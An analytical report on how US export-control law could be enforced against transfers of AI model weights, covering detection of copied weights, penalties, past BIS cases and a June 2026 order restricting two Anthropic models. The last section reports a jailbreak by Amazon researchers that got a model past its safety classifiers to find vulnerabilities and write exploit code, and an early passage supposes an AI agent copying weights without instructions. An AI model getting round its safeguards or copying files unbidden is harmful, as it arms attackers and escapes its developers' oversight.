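An investigator can easily identify an exact copy by running the original and the suspected copy through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Two different files almost never produce the same code, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical.

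Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, so a thief could defeat this test with a minute of fine-tuning. The investigator would then have to compare the weights themselves. Suppose three weights in the original are 0.4127, −0.0893 and 0.2051. After light fine-tuning, they might be 0.4131, −0.0890 and 0.2049. If the thief instead compressed the original by storing each number less precisely, they might be 0.41, −0.09 and 0.21.

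Billions of similar weights in the same order would be hard to explain unless one model was copied from the other. Training usually starts from random numbers, so even two models with the same architecture and training data end up with very different weights. A thief could rearrange parts of the model without changing its answers, but an expert could often reverse this. Copying would be harder to detect if the thief heavily retrained the model or blended its weights with another model's.

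Even if an expert proves that one model descends from another, a court may have to decide whether the new model is the controlled item. The answer could depend on how BIS worded its letter. If the letter named only the original, the defense could argue that a heavily retrained version was a different model. BIS could reduce this risk by writing the letter to cover modified versions too.

Prosecutors could also avoid the argument by focusing on the first transfer. If the engineer sent the original weights abroad and the buyer changed them later, the changes would not undo the violation. The modified file would be evidence of what the engineer had sent.

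BIS would need access to the developer's original for any of these comparisons. ECRA generally exempts information gathered in investigations from public disclosure, but if a case went to trial, the defendant's experts would also need to examine the evidence. A judge can restrict who sees it and where. The developer may still hesitate to let another copy of its most valuable file leave its premises.

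### Proving who sent it, where it went and why

The developer's logs identify an account but don't prove who used it. The engineer could say that someone stole the password, or that an AI agent copied the file without instructions. Investigators would need other evidence, such as records from the engineer's laptop or security footage of the engineer at the keyboard.

Tracing an intruder is harder. A commenter on the Export Law Blog wrote in 2013 that hackers pass through five or more computers, so the only address the victim sees may belong to a home user whose computer the hackers have taken over.

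An engineer who copies the weights to a private cloud account might not be exporting them. If the server is in the United States and nobody else has access, the weights haven't left the country. If the server is abroad, the carve-out for encrypted storage might still apply unless prosecutors can show that the engineer gave someone the key.

The case could be simpler if the engineer is a foreign person, because opening the weights without the required license could itself be a violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* requires authorization for any act that causes a controlled release "to yourself or another person". But no court seems to have decided whether access to weights is a release.

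For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the engineer acted willfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. BIS sent its letter to the company, so prosecutors would want evidence that the engineer had heard about it, such as an email to staff.

BIS can usually impose a civil fine without proving willfulness, and it needs to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred. Evidence that is insufficient for a criminal conviction could therefore support a fine. The accused can demand a hearing before BIS imposes the fine.

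### Fines, prison and export bans

BIS doesn't punish every violation it finds. Under its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases*, BIS can close a case, send a warning letter, require training or other remedies, seek a fine, or refer the case to the Justice Department. It can both refer a case and seek a fine.

Each criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*. A convicted defendant also forfeits property used in the crime, the proceeds and the exported item.

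The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation every year, but it didn't in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explained that a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the increase.

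Many small sales can therefore add up to a large fine. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes 18 violations by a California company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. Twice the value of those sales is about $800,000, but 18 times the fixed sum is $6.7 million. The company settled for a suspended penalty of $1.7 million, which it generally won't have to pay if it follows the settlement's terms.

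BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. The order also bars others from taking part in export transactions with them. For a developer with customers around the world, losing export privileges could easily cost more than a fine.

BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the party it names. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. If BIS learned that a company was about to send its weights to a prohibited buyer, such an order might stop the transfer, but someone stealing the weights would probably ignore it.

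After some criminal convictions, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years. The qualifying crimes include export violations, smuggling, certain espionage offenses, conspiracy and false statements, but not theft of trade secrets.

BIS can add a foreign recipient to the Entity List. According to GAO, a listing requires a reasonable belief that the recipient is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. That is much easier to establish than a crime. A listing can cut a Chinese company off from American chips and future models, but it can't make the company delete weights it already has.

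### A $50 million sale and a free download

Suppose a developer sells a foreign customer a copy of its model for $50 million without the required export license. The maximum civil fine is twice the transaction's value, or $100 million. If the developer instead lets the customer download the same weights for free, twice the value is zero, so the maximum is the fixed sum of $374,474. The maximum fine for the sale is about 267 times the maximum for the free download.

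BIS starts settlement negotiations from a base penalty that depends on whether the case was "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. BIS can then adjust it for other factors, up to the legal maximum.

| Type of case | Base amount for the $50 million sale | Base amount for the free download |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to $25 million | $0 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to $50 million | $0 |
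| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to $50 million | Up to $187,237 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to $100 million | Up to $374,474 |

The maximum penalty for the free download in this table applies only if BIS accepts that the download's value is zero. The guidance lets BIS consider an item's market value, or the economic benefit to the exporter, when it can't otherwise determine the value of a transaction. If other customers pay $50 million for the same weights, BIS could try to use that price, which would bring the maximum back to $100 million.

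The developer would answer that BIS can determine the value, because the price was zero. BIS's argument would be stronger if the free copy was part of a larger deal, such as an agreement to buy computing services, and weaker against a university that gained nothing. The guidance also applies only to settlements, so in a contested case the argument would depend on ECRA itself, which refers simply to the value of the transaction.

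### Multiplying the fine by the chance of punishment

A company that thinks only about money might compare its profit from an illegal transfer with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose BIS has a 20 percent chance of noticing the transfer and, if it does, a 25 percent chance of proving the case. The chance of a fine is then 5 percent. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

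If the chance of punishment is 5 percent, the expected fine for the $50 million sale is at most $5 million, a tenth of the price. That chance would have to reach 50 percent for the expected fine to equal the price. For the free download, the expected fine at 5 percent is about $18,700, less than many companies would pay a lawyer to review the transfer.

Besides a fine, most companies risk a denial order, damage to their reputation and prison for their executives, and many would obey the law anyway. But the calculation shows that a high maximum fine achieves little if BIS rarely detects transfers. Making punishment ten times as likely raises the expected fine as much as making the fine ten times as large, and it would probably deter more people, since criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

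Higher fines would have even less effect on people beyond BIS's reach. A foreign intelligence service doesn't expect to pay a fine at all.

### When the developer is the victim

If outsiders broke into the Seattle developer's systems and sent the weights to China, the developer probably would not have violated the EAR, because the rule on releases requires authorization from whoever causes the release. ExportComplianceManager (2023), a trade magazine, calls this rule a safe harbor for hacking victims, since it makes the hacker responsible rather than the company that put the technology on its network.

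The magazine contrasts this with the State Department's rules on arms exports, under which the theft of unencrypted data may still count as a controlled event. It advises victims to consider disclosing the theft.

The safe harbor doesn't offer complete protection. The release rule doesn't mention hacking, and ECRA also forbids anyone to "permit" a violation. BIS could argue that a developer permitted a theft by ignoring repeated warnings about an unprotected server. That argument would be hard to sustain after an ordinary break-in, particularly if the intruders worked for a foreign government. A criminal charge would be harder still, because prosecutors would have to prove that the developer acted willfully.

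A developer whose weights are stolen can also be a violator if it broke a separate rule. It might have failed to maintain security measures that its export license required. Or it might have given a foreign contractor a password to controlled weights without the necessary license, and a thief might then have used the contractor's account. In that case, the developer would be responsible for giving the contractor access, and the thief for the theft. According to the Export Law Blog, BIS has previously treated a password as the means of a release, when it charged the company Intevac over a Russian employee's login.

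The developer could also become liable after the theft by lying to investigators or knowingly providing technical support for the stolen copy. Under BIS's guidance, deliberately failing to disclose a significant violation is a reason for a larger fine only if the company committed the violation itself.

BIS has a practical reason to treat developers whose weights are stolen mainly as victims. A developer that expects a fine will probably call its lawyers before BIS, and evidence of the intrusion may disappear in the meantime. But if developers never face consequences for careless security, BIS loses one way to make them guard their weights.

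### The Linwei Ding prosecution

The FBI can pursue an insider without using export law. It investigated Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer who took confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* charged him with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage, but not with an export violation.

Ding, who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company in China. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

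The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. They were not model weights, but an employee could copy weights in much the same way.

After an 11-day trial in January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so, and Chhabria found too little evidence of either.

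Timing was part of the problem. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The judge focused on Ding's intent between September and December 2023, months after the uploads. Prosecutors might have relied on the December download instead, but Chhabria doubted that they had presented it to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

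Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). A defendant who copied weights could make the same argument, since the developer would still have the original.

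The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19, 2026, the State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the start-up program MiraclePlus and three related entities. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government had first applied that February to a Russian national and two companies. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026) presents such sanctions as a response to thieves, and beneficiaries of theft, whom US courts can't reach. The October sanctions forbid Americans to buy significant amounts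 of the five entities' shares or bonds, which may not matter much to a company with Chinese investors.

An export charge against Ding would not have required any intent to benefit the Chinese government. But prosecutors would have had to show that the files needed a license and that he had exported or released them. That could have been difficult, because prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China (2026). His Chinese nationality also doesn't settle whether he released the files to a foreign person by opening them, since a lawful permanent resident doesn't count as a foreign person.

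Theft of weights will often be easier to prosecute under trade-secret law than under export law, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the file left the country. Trade-secret law is little help when a developer chooses to send its own weights abroad, because the developer hasn't stolen anything. Only export law would cover that transfer, and BIS would be responsible for investigating it.

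## Past cases involving software, technical data and foreign employees

BIS does not appear to have publicly penalized anyone for exporting model weights. Its closest experience is with software and technical data, such as blueprints, which people can also send abroad by download or email. BIS has imposed some large penalties in these cases, but the companies had kept years of emails and customer records, and in at least three of the four main cases someone voluntarily reported the violations to the government.

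| Company | What it exported, and how | How the government learned | Years of violations | Year of penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Chip-design equipment, software and technology, by sale, loan and download | Not public | 2015–2021 | 2025 | $95.3 million to BIS |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software; delivery method for the software not public | The company disclosed it | 2020–2024 | 2026 | $36.2 million to BIS |
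| SAP | Software downloads and cloud services used in Iran | The company disclosed it | 2010–2017 | 2021 | $8.4 million to three agencies |
| 3D Systems | Design files, by email to China and on a server in Germany | A defense contractor reported it | 2012–2019 | 2023 | $2.8 million to BIS |

### Downloads, updates and copies on foreign servers

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and equipment for designing chips. It admitted the conduct behind 61 charges in the *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Three of the charges closely resemble what could happen with model weights. Between September 2016 and December 2021, the Russian chipmaker Mikron and the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC downloaded Cadence software after BIS had added them to the Entity List. Cadence had a procedure for cutting off listed customers,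 but gaps in its systems let these three companies keep downloading.

This did less harm than it might have, because Cadence did not give these customers the license keys they needed to use most of the software. Model weights normally don't require a license key. If a developer forgot to close a listed customer's download account, the customer would probably get a working model.

SAP, a German software company, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Between January 2010 and September 2017, users in Iran downloaded its products, upgrades and patches more than 25,000 times, according to *Cooperation and a commitment to a compliance program* (2021), an account of the case by the law firm Thompson Coburn. Auditors had warned senior managers that SAP was not screening customers' network addresses to block downloads from embargoed countries. Such screening is cheap and would probably have stopped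 many of the downloads, though not those by users who hid their location.

About 2,360 users in Iran also accessed US cloud services run by companies that SAP had bought, according to the Department of Justice. This part of the case is a weak precedent for AI models that a developer hosts on its own servers, because US sanctions on Iran are broader than the EAR. The sanctions cover services as well as goods, and the Treasury Department's sanctions office, OFAC, counted the sale of cloud subscriptions that customers' employees used in Iran among SAP's violations. Under the EAR, BIS has generally not treated the use of hosted software as an export.

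A company can also export software without any employee deciding to send it. In October 2026, Lambda Research, a Massachusetts company that makes software for designing lenses and lighting, agreed to pay $2 million over 66 alleged violations. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS Announces $2 Million Settlement with Lambda Research Corporation* (2026), some of the charges concerned automatic updates sent to customers after BIS had put those customers on the Entity List. At least some of Lambda's software was EAR99, the category that probably covers most unpublished weights today. An AI developer that automatically sends new versions of a model to its customers' machines could break the law in the same way.

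3D Systems, based in South Carolina, exported some files by backing up its email. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its Quickparts business, which made parts to order, sent customers' blueprints and design files to manufacturers abroad to get price quotes. Quickparts employees' emails, with controlled drawings attached, were also stored on a server in Germany that held a full copy of another server. Export Compliance Daily's *US Fines 3D Printing Company for Illegal Tech Exports, Including to China* (2023) reported that BIS treated this storage as an export that needed a license. The storage counted as an export even if nobody in Germany read the emails.

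The German server is probably the best precedent for a developer that copies its weights to a foreign cloud region. End-to-end encryption would generally solve the problem for a backup, but not for a copy that computers in that region use to run the model.

### Foreign software made with American technology

In the Bosch case, a German company sold German products to a Chinese company. The foreign direct product rule gave the United States authority over those products. Under this rule, some items made abroad are subject to the EAR if the factory that makes them, or a major part of it, is the product of certain American technology. In August 2020, BIS widened the version of this rule that applies to Huawei.

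Most of the sales were of motion and pressure sensors for phones and cars. The software, CycurHSM, runs on a security component inside a car's control chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a Bosch subsidiary called ETAS sold the software and its updates to Huawei six times between December 2020 and April 2024, for about $1.9 million. BIS did not specify whether ETAS delivered them by download or on a physical device.

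ETAS had tested each version of the software on microcontrollers (small computers on a chip) that a non-American company had made using American technology. BIS counts testing as part of production, so it considered the microcontrollers a major component of the "plant" that produced the software. Bosch's compliance staff had looked at the rule in 2020 and wrongly concluded that it covered only physical goods.

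BIS could perhaps apply the same reasoning to model weights. If testing firmware on a microcontroller is enough to require a license, a European company that trains a model on American-designed chips and sells the weights to Huawei might also need one, even though BIS has repealed its rule on weights. But Bosch settled, so no court has ruled on BIS's interpretation, and a data center may not count as a plant. A foreign AI company is also unlikely to realize it might need a license, given that Bosch got the licensing rule wrong despite having more than 400,000 employees and its own trade compliance staff.

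### How the government found out

Bosch discovered the violations itself and reported them to BIS and the Justice Department before it had finished investigating. The Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute, partly because of the disclosure. A criminal conviction would have required willful violations, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were not willful.

Bosch had missed many earlier chances to find the problem. In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch warned it in writing that selling the resulting products to Huawei might be illegal. In June 2023, a chip manufacturer that Bosch was considering as a new supplier gave a similar warning and mentioned the $300 million penalty against Seagate. A compliance employee in Germany dismissed the warning as the manufacturer's "internal policy", and a Bosch manager concluded that the manufacturer was unsuitable.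 For most of the period, Bosch had only one employee in the United States whose main job was advising on US export controls.

At least two outside companies may therefore have had reason to suspect a violation before Bosch disclosed it. BIS did not mention a tip from either. A supplier that has protected itself with a warning letter has little reason to report its customer, and companies that rent chips to AI developers would probably behave the same way.

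SAP also disclosed its violations voluntarily, and the investigation that followed took three years, according to Hunton's *SAP Non-Prosecution Agreement Signals a New Standard for Compliance* (2021). Whistleblowers had complained to the company as early as 2011 that its business partners were selling to foreign companies with Iranian ties. Thompson Coburn noted that SAP failed to investigate several of these complaints.

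In the 3D Systems case, a defense contractor noticed from a price quote that a supplier planned to make its parts in Asia using controlled technology, and reported this to the government. WTTL's *Blueprint and Alloy Exports Yield BIS Settlement* quotes a statement that the contractor's report made the case possible. The contractor found out only because the design files were going to be turned into physical parts, and someone had to tell the contractor where. A company can run stolen or unlicensed weights on its own servers without telling anyone.

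Cadence is the case the government is most likely to have found by itself. The company did not voluntarily disclose the violations to the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025). BIS did not explain in its order how the investigation began, but it cited an April 2021 *Washington Post* article reporting that the Chinese chip designer Phytium had used American design tools to make chips for a military supercomputer. Cadence had transferred software to Phytium by then, but BIS may already have known about the transfer.

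BIS has been open about how much it relies on companies to report themselves. In a December 2024 speech, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, its head of enforcement at the time said that exporters had shipped dual-use items more than 32 million times in 2021, and that BIS had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, or one person for every 170,000 exports. Axelrod concluded that BIS could not possibly protect American technology through investigation alone. The 32 million figure presumably excludes most downloads and emails, which exporters don't have to declare.

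Axelrod also reported that companies were making nearly 70 percent more significant disclosures than before BIS changed its policy to encourage them. The policy should help BIS learn about mistakes by developers that have lawyers and want to stay on good terms with the government, but it won't lead thieves to report themselves.

### The paper trail at Cadence

Most of the Cadence case concerned a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. BIS alleged that CSCC was another name for China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university that had been on the Entity List since February 2015. Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or loaned CSCC about $45.3 million of products in 56 transactions.

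BIS could fine Cadence over the downloads by Mikron, Huawei and SMIC without proving what the company knew. For the sales and loans to CSCC, it chose charges that depended on the subsidiary having reason to know who the customer was. The subsidiary's employees had left a great deal of evidence of this. In May 2015, one told colleagues by email to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". Staff addressed training invitations for CSCC's engineers to the university and wrote that the university would pay their expenses. A sales representative named the university twice in an expense report. Technicians who visited to install or repair equipment described a military campus with no internet access.

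Cadence's finance department had some of the evidence. CSCC's address in the customer database, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but the university had an address at 54 Deya Road. In April 2020, a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English, and a colleague found nothing in Chinese either. After that exchange, Cadence exported another $15.6 million in products to CSCC.

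Cadence's American lawyers noticed the warning signs in September 2020, while reviewing customers because of a change in the regulations, and stopped exports to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, even though employees knew the two were closely linked and one called them "the same customer". Cadence's transfer of the software and design technology was a separate violation, because the company had reason to know that the original exports were illegal.

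A developer that licensed its weights to a front company over several years would probably leave similar evidence, including contracts, credit checks and emails about technical support. BIS says it investigated Cadence jointly with the FBI, and the two agencies would presumably use the same methods to investigate such a developer.

Copying a weights file once may leave only a line in an access log. If the person who copied it tells nobody, investigators will have no emails about the buyer's identity and no technician who has been to the buyer's building. They would have to use other evidence to prove nearly everything that Cadence's employees had written down.

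### Large penalties, mostly for hardware

Kessler told Congress that the Cadence and Bosch settlements were landmark cases and described the Cadence case as one about chip-design software. But software made up 6 percent of the value of Cadence's sales and loans to CSCC. Equipment made up about 70 percent, and the other 24 percent was design technology, here ready-made pieces of chip designs. At Bosch, software was less than 3 percent of the $72.4 million total.

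Software and technology accounted for about $15.4 million of the $117.7 million total in the two cases, or 13 percent. (BIS did not put a value on the downloads by Mikron, Huawei and SMIC, and some of the equipment Cadence loaned came with software.) The size of the penalties is therefore poor evidence of how BIS would punish a company that exported only files.

The size of the penalties depended heavily on the value of the sales. Bosch's penalty was half the value of its transactions, almost to the dollar, which is the highest base amount in BIS's guidelines for a self-disclosed case that is not egregious. Cadence's penalty was slightly more than twice the value of its dealings with CSCC. If Cadence had been charged only over the three sets of downloads, BIS could have had trouble justifying a large fine, because the customers could not use most of what they downloaded.

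According to Diaz Trade Law, BIS completed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and imposed more than $108 million in civil penalties. Cadence's penalty made up about 88 percent of that total, although BIS agreed to credit half of it against what the company paid in its criminal case, in which it pleaded guilty. Cadence's combined payments came to more than $140 million.

3D Systems owed much more to other agencies than to BIS. *BIS Imposes $2.77 Million Penalty On 3d Printing Company* (2023) reports a BIS penalty of $2,777,750. Bloomberg Law's *3D Systems Corp to Settle $4.5 Million False Claims Allegations* (2023) reports that the company settled with the State Department, which controls exports of military technology, for $20 million and with the Justice Department for up to $4.54 million. The Justice Department's claim was based on the company's NASA and Defense Department contracts,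 so an AI developer without government contracts would not face a similar claim.

### The delay before a penalty

BIS penalized Cadence almost ten years after the first illegal sale and three and a half years after the last illegal download. SAP settled more than 11 years after its first violation. Manufactur3D (2023), a trade publication, places the 3D Systems violations between 2012 and 2019, so that case also took about 11 years from the first violation. The Bosch case was the quickest, taking a little under six years from the first sale and 21 months from the last.

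Part of the delay comes from violations that continued for years before anyone reported them. Companies negotiating a settlement also often agree to extend the usual five-year deadline for bringing a case, which may be why BIS could still charge Cadence over sales from 2015. A suspect in China would have no reason to agree to an extension.

A delay of several years would matter more for weights than for most of these products. AI models improve so quickly that a buyer could use an illegally exported model for its entire useful life before BIS imposed a penalty. The penalty might still deter other companies, but it would not take anything useful away from the buyer.

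BIS can act faster with a temporary denial order, which doesn't require a finished investigation. In 2022 it issued one against three North Carolina companies, Rapid Cut, Quicksilver Manufacturing and US Prototype, which it accused of sharing sensitive technical drawings with manufacturers in China, according to 3D Printing Industry. The order could stop the companies from exporting more drawings but couldn't recover any already sent.

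### Foreign employees

BIS has penalized companies over deemed exports, but usually for much less than it penalized Cadence. In 2014, Intevac, a California company that makes equipment for producing hard disks, settled charges that included giving a Russian employee access to controlled technology. It paid $115,000, less than 1/800 of Cadence's penalty.

Because a deemed export happens inside one company, BIS will usually learn of it only if the company comes forward or an employee complains. A prospective buyer's lawyers may also find the problem while preparing to acquire the company. SAP learned this way that the cloud companies it was acquiring had weak export compliance controls, but it let them continue operating as before.

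In one of its audits of deemed-export controls, in 2002, GAO found that BIS looked for possible violations mainly by screening visa applications from people abroad. This missed foreigners who were already in the United States, perhaps as students, and changed their immigration status to take a job. GAO also found that BIS was not checking whether companies obeyed the conditions in their deemed-export licenses. Those conditions often limit which technology an employee can see, so without checks BIS depends heavily on the employer's honesty.

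In a 2011 audit (GAO-11-354), GAO again found weaknesses in how the government identified foreigners who might be working with controlled technology without a license. It recommended that Commerce make better use of immigration records.

The most useful change took effect in February 2011. Since then, employers who petition for an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, or for a few other work visas have had to certify either that they don't need an export license to release technology to the worker, or that they need one and will keep the technology from the worker until they have it. This makes it harder for a company to claim that it never considered the rules, and a false answer could itself be a crime.

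But the form records only what the employer believed when it filed the petition. Suppose an AI developer hires a Chinese engineer in 2026, when no license is needed, and in 2027 BIS sends the developer an is-informed letter about one of its models. The original answer was correct, but BIS can't tell from the form whether the engineer now has access to the weights. Students on ordinary student visas don't go through this petition, so it doesn't cover many of the people who train models at universities.

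It is hard to tell whether BIS now catches more violations of this kind, because GAO's 2025 audit does not list them separately in its workload figures. Export Enforcement has more people than in 2011, but most AI laboratories in the United States employ foreign researchers.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

All of these cases involve files that companies kept private. The nearest precedent for enforcing controls on public files is section 734.7(c) of the EAR, the gun-file exception to the exclusion for published material. It covers ready-to-use files for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that holds the firing mechanism), on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

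The rule took effect in March 2020, but several states had sued, and a federal court in Seattle kept the files under the State Department's stricter regulations until 2021. The rule allows a website to offer the files to people in the United States if the site keeps foreign persons from downloading them.

BIS does not appear to have announced any penalty for breaking this rule. The big American hosting sites may comply, BIS may have sent warnings without publicizing them, or it may not look very hard for violations. Gun files are small, easy to copy and available on foreign sites, so fining one American for posting a file would do little to reduce access to it.

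BIS could write a similar rule for weights, perhaps one that keeps certain kinds controlled even if someone posts them publicly in a form that is ready to run. Large models might be somewhat easier to police than gun files, because few sites will host a terabyte for free and a popular download of that size is easy to notice. Someone posting a small biological AI model would not face either obstacle.

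Identifying controlled model weights would be much harder than identifying gun files. A BIS analyst can open a gun file in ordinary design software and see a receiver. In a weights file, the analyst would see only a long list of numbers and would have to run and test the model to learn whether it was dangerous. Someone could also post a slightly altered version under a new name every week.

### The cases that nobody finds

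Known cases are a biased sample of violations because BIS can only penalize what it finds. A company with invoices, customer accounts and a legal department is easier to find than a person who sends a file to a friend. An example with invented numbers shows that the bias can be very large.

Suppose that over ten years established companies make 40 illegal file transfers and BIS learns of ten. Individuals who leave almost no records make another 60, and BIS learns of one. The public record of penalties then contains 11 cases, ten of them against companies. If individuals had instead made 600 illegal transfers and BIS had still learned of only one, the record would be the same, even though BIS would have missed 599 transfers by individuals instead of 59.

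A few past cases involved individuals who acted secretly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it worked with the Justice Department on the case of a program administrator at a NASA contractor who pleaded guilty after secretly sending aeronautics software to Beihang University. The university was on the Entity List for its work on Chinese military rockets and drones. Axelrod mentioned this case alongside the arrest of a defendant accused of planning to steal Google's AI technology. So investigators can catch insiders, at least when their employer keeps good records and cooperates.

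Leaks of model weights are subject to the same bias. In 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA online, a model Meta had offered only to approved researchers. The public learned of the leak because anyone could download the files. If one of those researchers had quietly given a copy to a single foreign laboratory, Meta might never have known.

BIS's past cases are a reasonable guide to what would happen if an American developer sold its weights to a Chinese military university under a false name. Investigators would have a good chance of proving the violation once they started looking, though the penalty could take years. The cases provide very little evidence of how often an employee or a foreign customer could pass on a copy undetected.

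## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department has applied export controls to AI models already in public use only once, in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The dispute was about what customers could get a hosted model to do, and nobody had reported any copying of the weights. The episode is therefore good evidence of how fast the government can stop a known company, but weak evidence of how well BIS could deal with an illegal transfer of weights.

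### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

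Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking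 the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The letter required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement also covered access by foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic employees who are foreign persons. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cited Bloomberg.

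US citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Reddie suggests the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic's explanation is still believable, because by its own account it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and it had an hour and a half to sort them by nationality.

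The total shutdown also made the order much easier to enforce. If Anthropic had blocked only foreign users, some would have regained access through an American friend's account, and somebody would have had to look for them.

### How the order ended

On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, who would decide, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

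Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. For a few days, the version with fewer safeguards was partly available while the safer one remained unavailable. This makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the model.

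*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30 and that Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Spencer Fane lists three commitments in the letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define what would count as a breach or offer a hearing or an appeal.

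The shutdown probably did not keep the reported ability away from anyone. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Lutnick could not have shut down with a letter to Anthropic. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

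### Lutnick's legal grounds

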